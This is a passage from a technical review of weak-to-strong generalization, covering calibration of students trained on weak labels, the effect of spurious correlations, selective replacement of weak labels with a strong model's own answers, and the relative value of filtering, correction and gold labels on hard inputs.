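where $d$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart the two models' predictions are. If the weak model always gives its label a probability of 95% and the student gives the same label 90%, $d$ is 0.017. The bound then allows their calibration errors to differ by 13 percentage points, although their confidences differ by only 5. It is thus informative mainly when the student nearly copies its supervisor, in which case it also inherits any poor calibration.

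Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to recognise harmless responses. More capable supervisors produced more accurate students, but the students' confidence did not always become more reliable. Their calibration error first fell and then rose as the supervisor grew. Larger students also tended to have higher calibration error.

### Errors from a shortcut

Weak models' errors can concentrate on inputs that contradict a shortcut, such as a water bird photographed on land. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* examines what happens when the share of such exceptions differs between the weak model's training data and the data it labels. In its theory for linear models, a student with enough weak labels always outperforms its supervisor if the two shares are equal. Otherwise, the gain tends to fall by an amount proportional to the square of the difference,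 so shares of 5% and 50% reduce the gain about twenty times as much as shares of 5% and 15%. If the shares differ and the exceptions are distinct enough from the other inputs, the student can be worse than its supervisor even with unlimited data.

Experiments on four image datasets, in which only the final layer was trained, broadly agreed with the theory. When the weak model had trained on few exceptions, the student gained more from similarly unbalanced data than from balanced data, even though balanced data usually make models less dependent on shortcuts. A likely reason is that such a weak model mislabels many of the exceptions, so adding exceptions also adds wrong labels that follow a rule. When the weak model had trained on balanced data, adding exceptions helped.

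After the usual training, the researchers kept only the inputs on which the student was most confident and trained it again on those inputs with their weak labels. The second round used a loss that penalises confident disagreement less than cross-entropy does. This method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the mean relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across datasets.

They also tested the filter and the new loss separately. When the weak model depended on the shortcut and the new data were balanced, the filter added 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points of accuracy and the new loss added 0.5 to 1.0. The filter removed exceptions at a higher rate than other inputs, yet accuracy on the worst group rose. This makes sense if most of the exceptions it removed had wrong labels. With a balanced weak model and unbalanced new data, the two contributed about equally, except on ImageNet-9,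 where the filter contributed more.

### Using the strong model's own answers

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use weak labels only for questions that the strong model probably cannot answer. They train the strong model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When the predicted probability exceeds 0.8, they replace the weak label with the model's own answer. They keep the other weak labels but adjust them slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

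The strong model was Qwen-14B and the weak model was either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) and common-sense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). The table gives PGR as a percentage.

| Training method | Weak model | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | GPT-2 | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| Confidence loss | GPT-2 | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 |
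| Selective | GPT-2 | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 |
| All weak labels | Qwen-1.8B | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Confidence loss | Qwen-1.8B | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| All weak labels plus extra gold labels | Qwen-1.8B | 64.4 | 33.1 | 29.7 |
| Selective | Qwen-1.8B | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

The rise from −10.8% to 14.9% on BoolQ with GPT-2 compares selective training with the confidence loss, which made the student worse than its supervisor. Ordinary training recovered 3.9% of the performance gap, and the best of the six alternatives recovered 5.5%. Selective training reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for ordinary training and 89.9% for training on gold labels.

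Part of the benefit comes from extra gold labels. Lang and colleagues used gold labels from ARC, another set of science questions, to teach the model to predict its own knowledge. Ordinary training does not use these labels. As a control, they added this extra training without selecting any labels. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the control produced about three quarters of the improvement over ordinary training on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA. Selecting and adjusting labels produced the rest.

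The selector is also least reliable on the hardest tasks. After training on ARC, it separated known from unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ, 0.79 on BoolQ, 0.64 on WinoGrande, and 0.48 on GSM8K, which is no better than chance. It reached only 0.69 on GSM8K even when trained on that dataset. Such a filter may therefore fail where weak labels are most likely to be wrong.

### Correction, filtering and gold labels on hard inputs

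Concentrated errors do the most harm when the student can recognise the affected inputs, the weak labels on those inputs are consistently wrong, and the student could otherwise have answered correctly. The student that copies the weak model on every hard review is an example, and class-averaged correction would not change any of its predicted classes.

| Remedy | Student's errors per 1,000 reviews | PGR |
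|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 0.47 |
| Class-averaged correction | 79 | 0.47 |
| Removing the hard reviews from training | 49 at best | 1 at best |
| Gold labels on all 100 hard reviews | 49 | 1 |

The last two rows assume that one can identify the hard reviews. Removing them works fully only if what the student learns from easy reviews also applies to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this using only correct labels. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest they did no better than without training, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, adding harder examples generally raised accuracy, though large models often did well after training on easy examples alone. Filtering therefore removes the wrong signal but can leave the student without a correct one for hard reviews.

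Gold labels on hard inputs supply that missing information, and a fairly small number may be enough. Seventy of the hundred hard reviews have wrong labels. Replacing the labels of 29 randomly chosen hard reviews would leave about 50 wrong, and further gold labels would make correct labels the majority. Reaching the same point with reviews chosen at random from the whole dataset would take about 290 gold labels. Students don't just follow the majority label, so these numbers indicate only the size of the advantage of choosing hard reviews.

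Random gold labels can also miss a rare kind of input. If that kind makes up a share $p$ of the data, the chance that $n$ random inputs include none of it is $(1-p)^n$, a factor that appears in Li and Cai's analysis of this problem. With 100 random gold labels, this chance is 37% for a kind that makes up 1% of inputs and 90% for one that makes up 0.1%.

Existing experiments only partly compare these remedies. Wei and colleagues compare correction with selection, but on human labels. Hendrycks and colleagues compare correction with training on gold labels alone, but on artificial errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* compares filtering with ordinary weak-to-strong training, and Lang and colleagues compare selection with other ways of using weak labels. None of these studies applies all three remedies to the same weak labels and student, or reserves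 a fixed number of gold labels for hard inputs.
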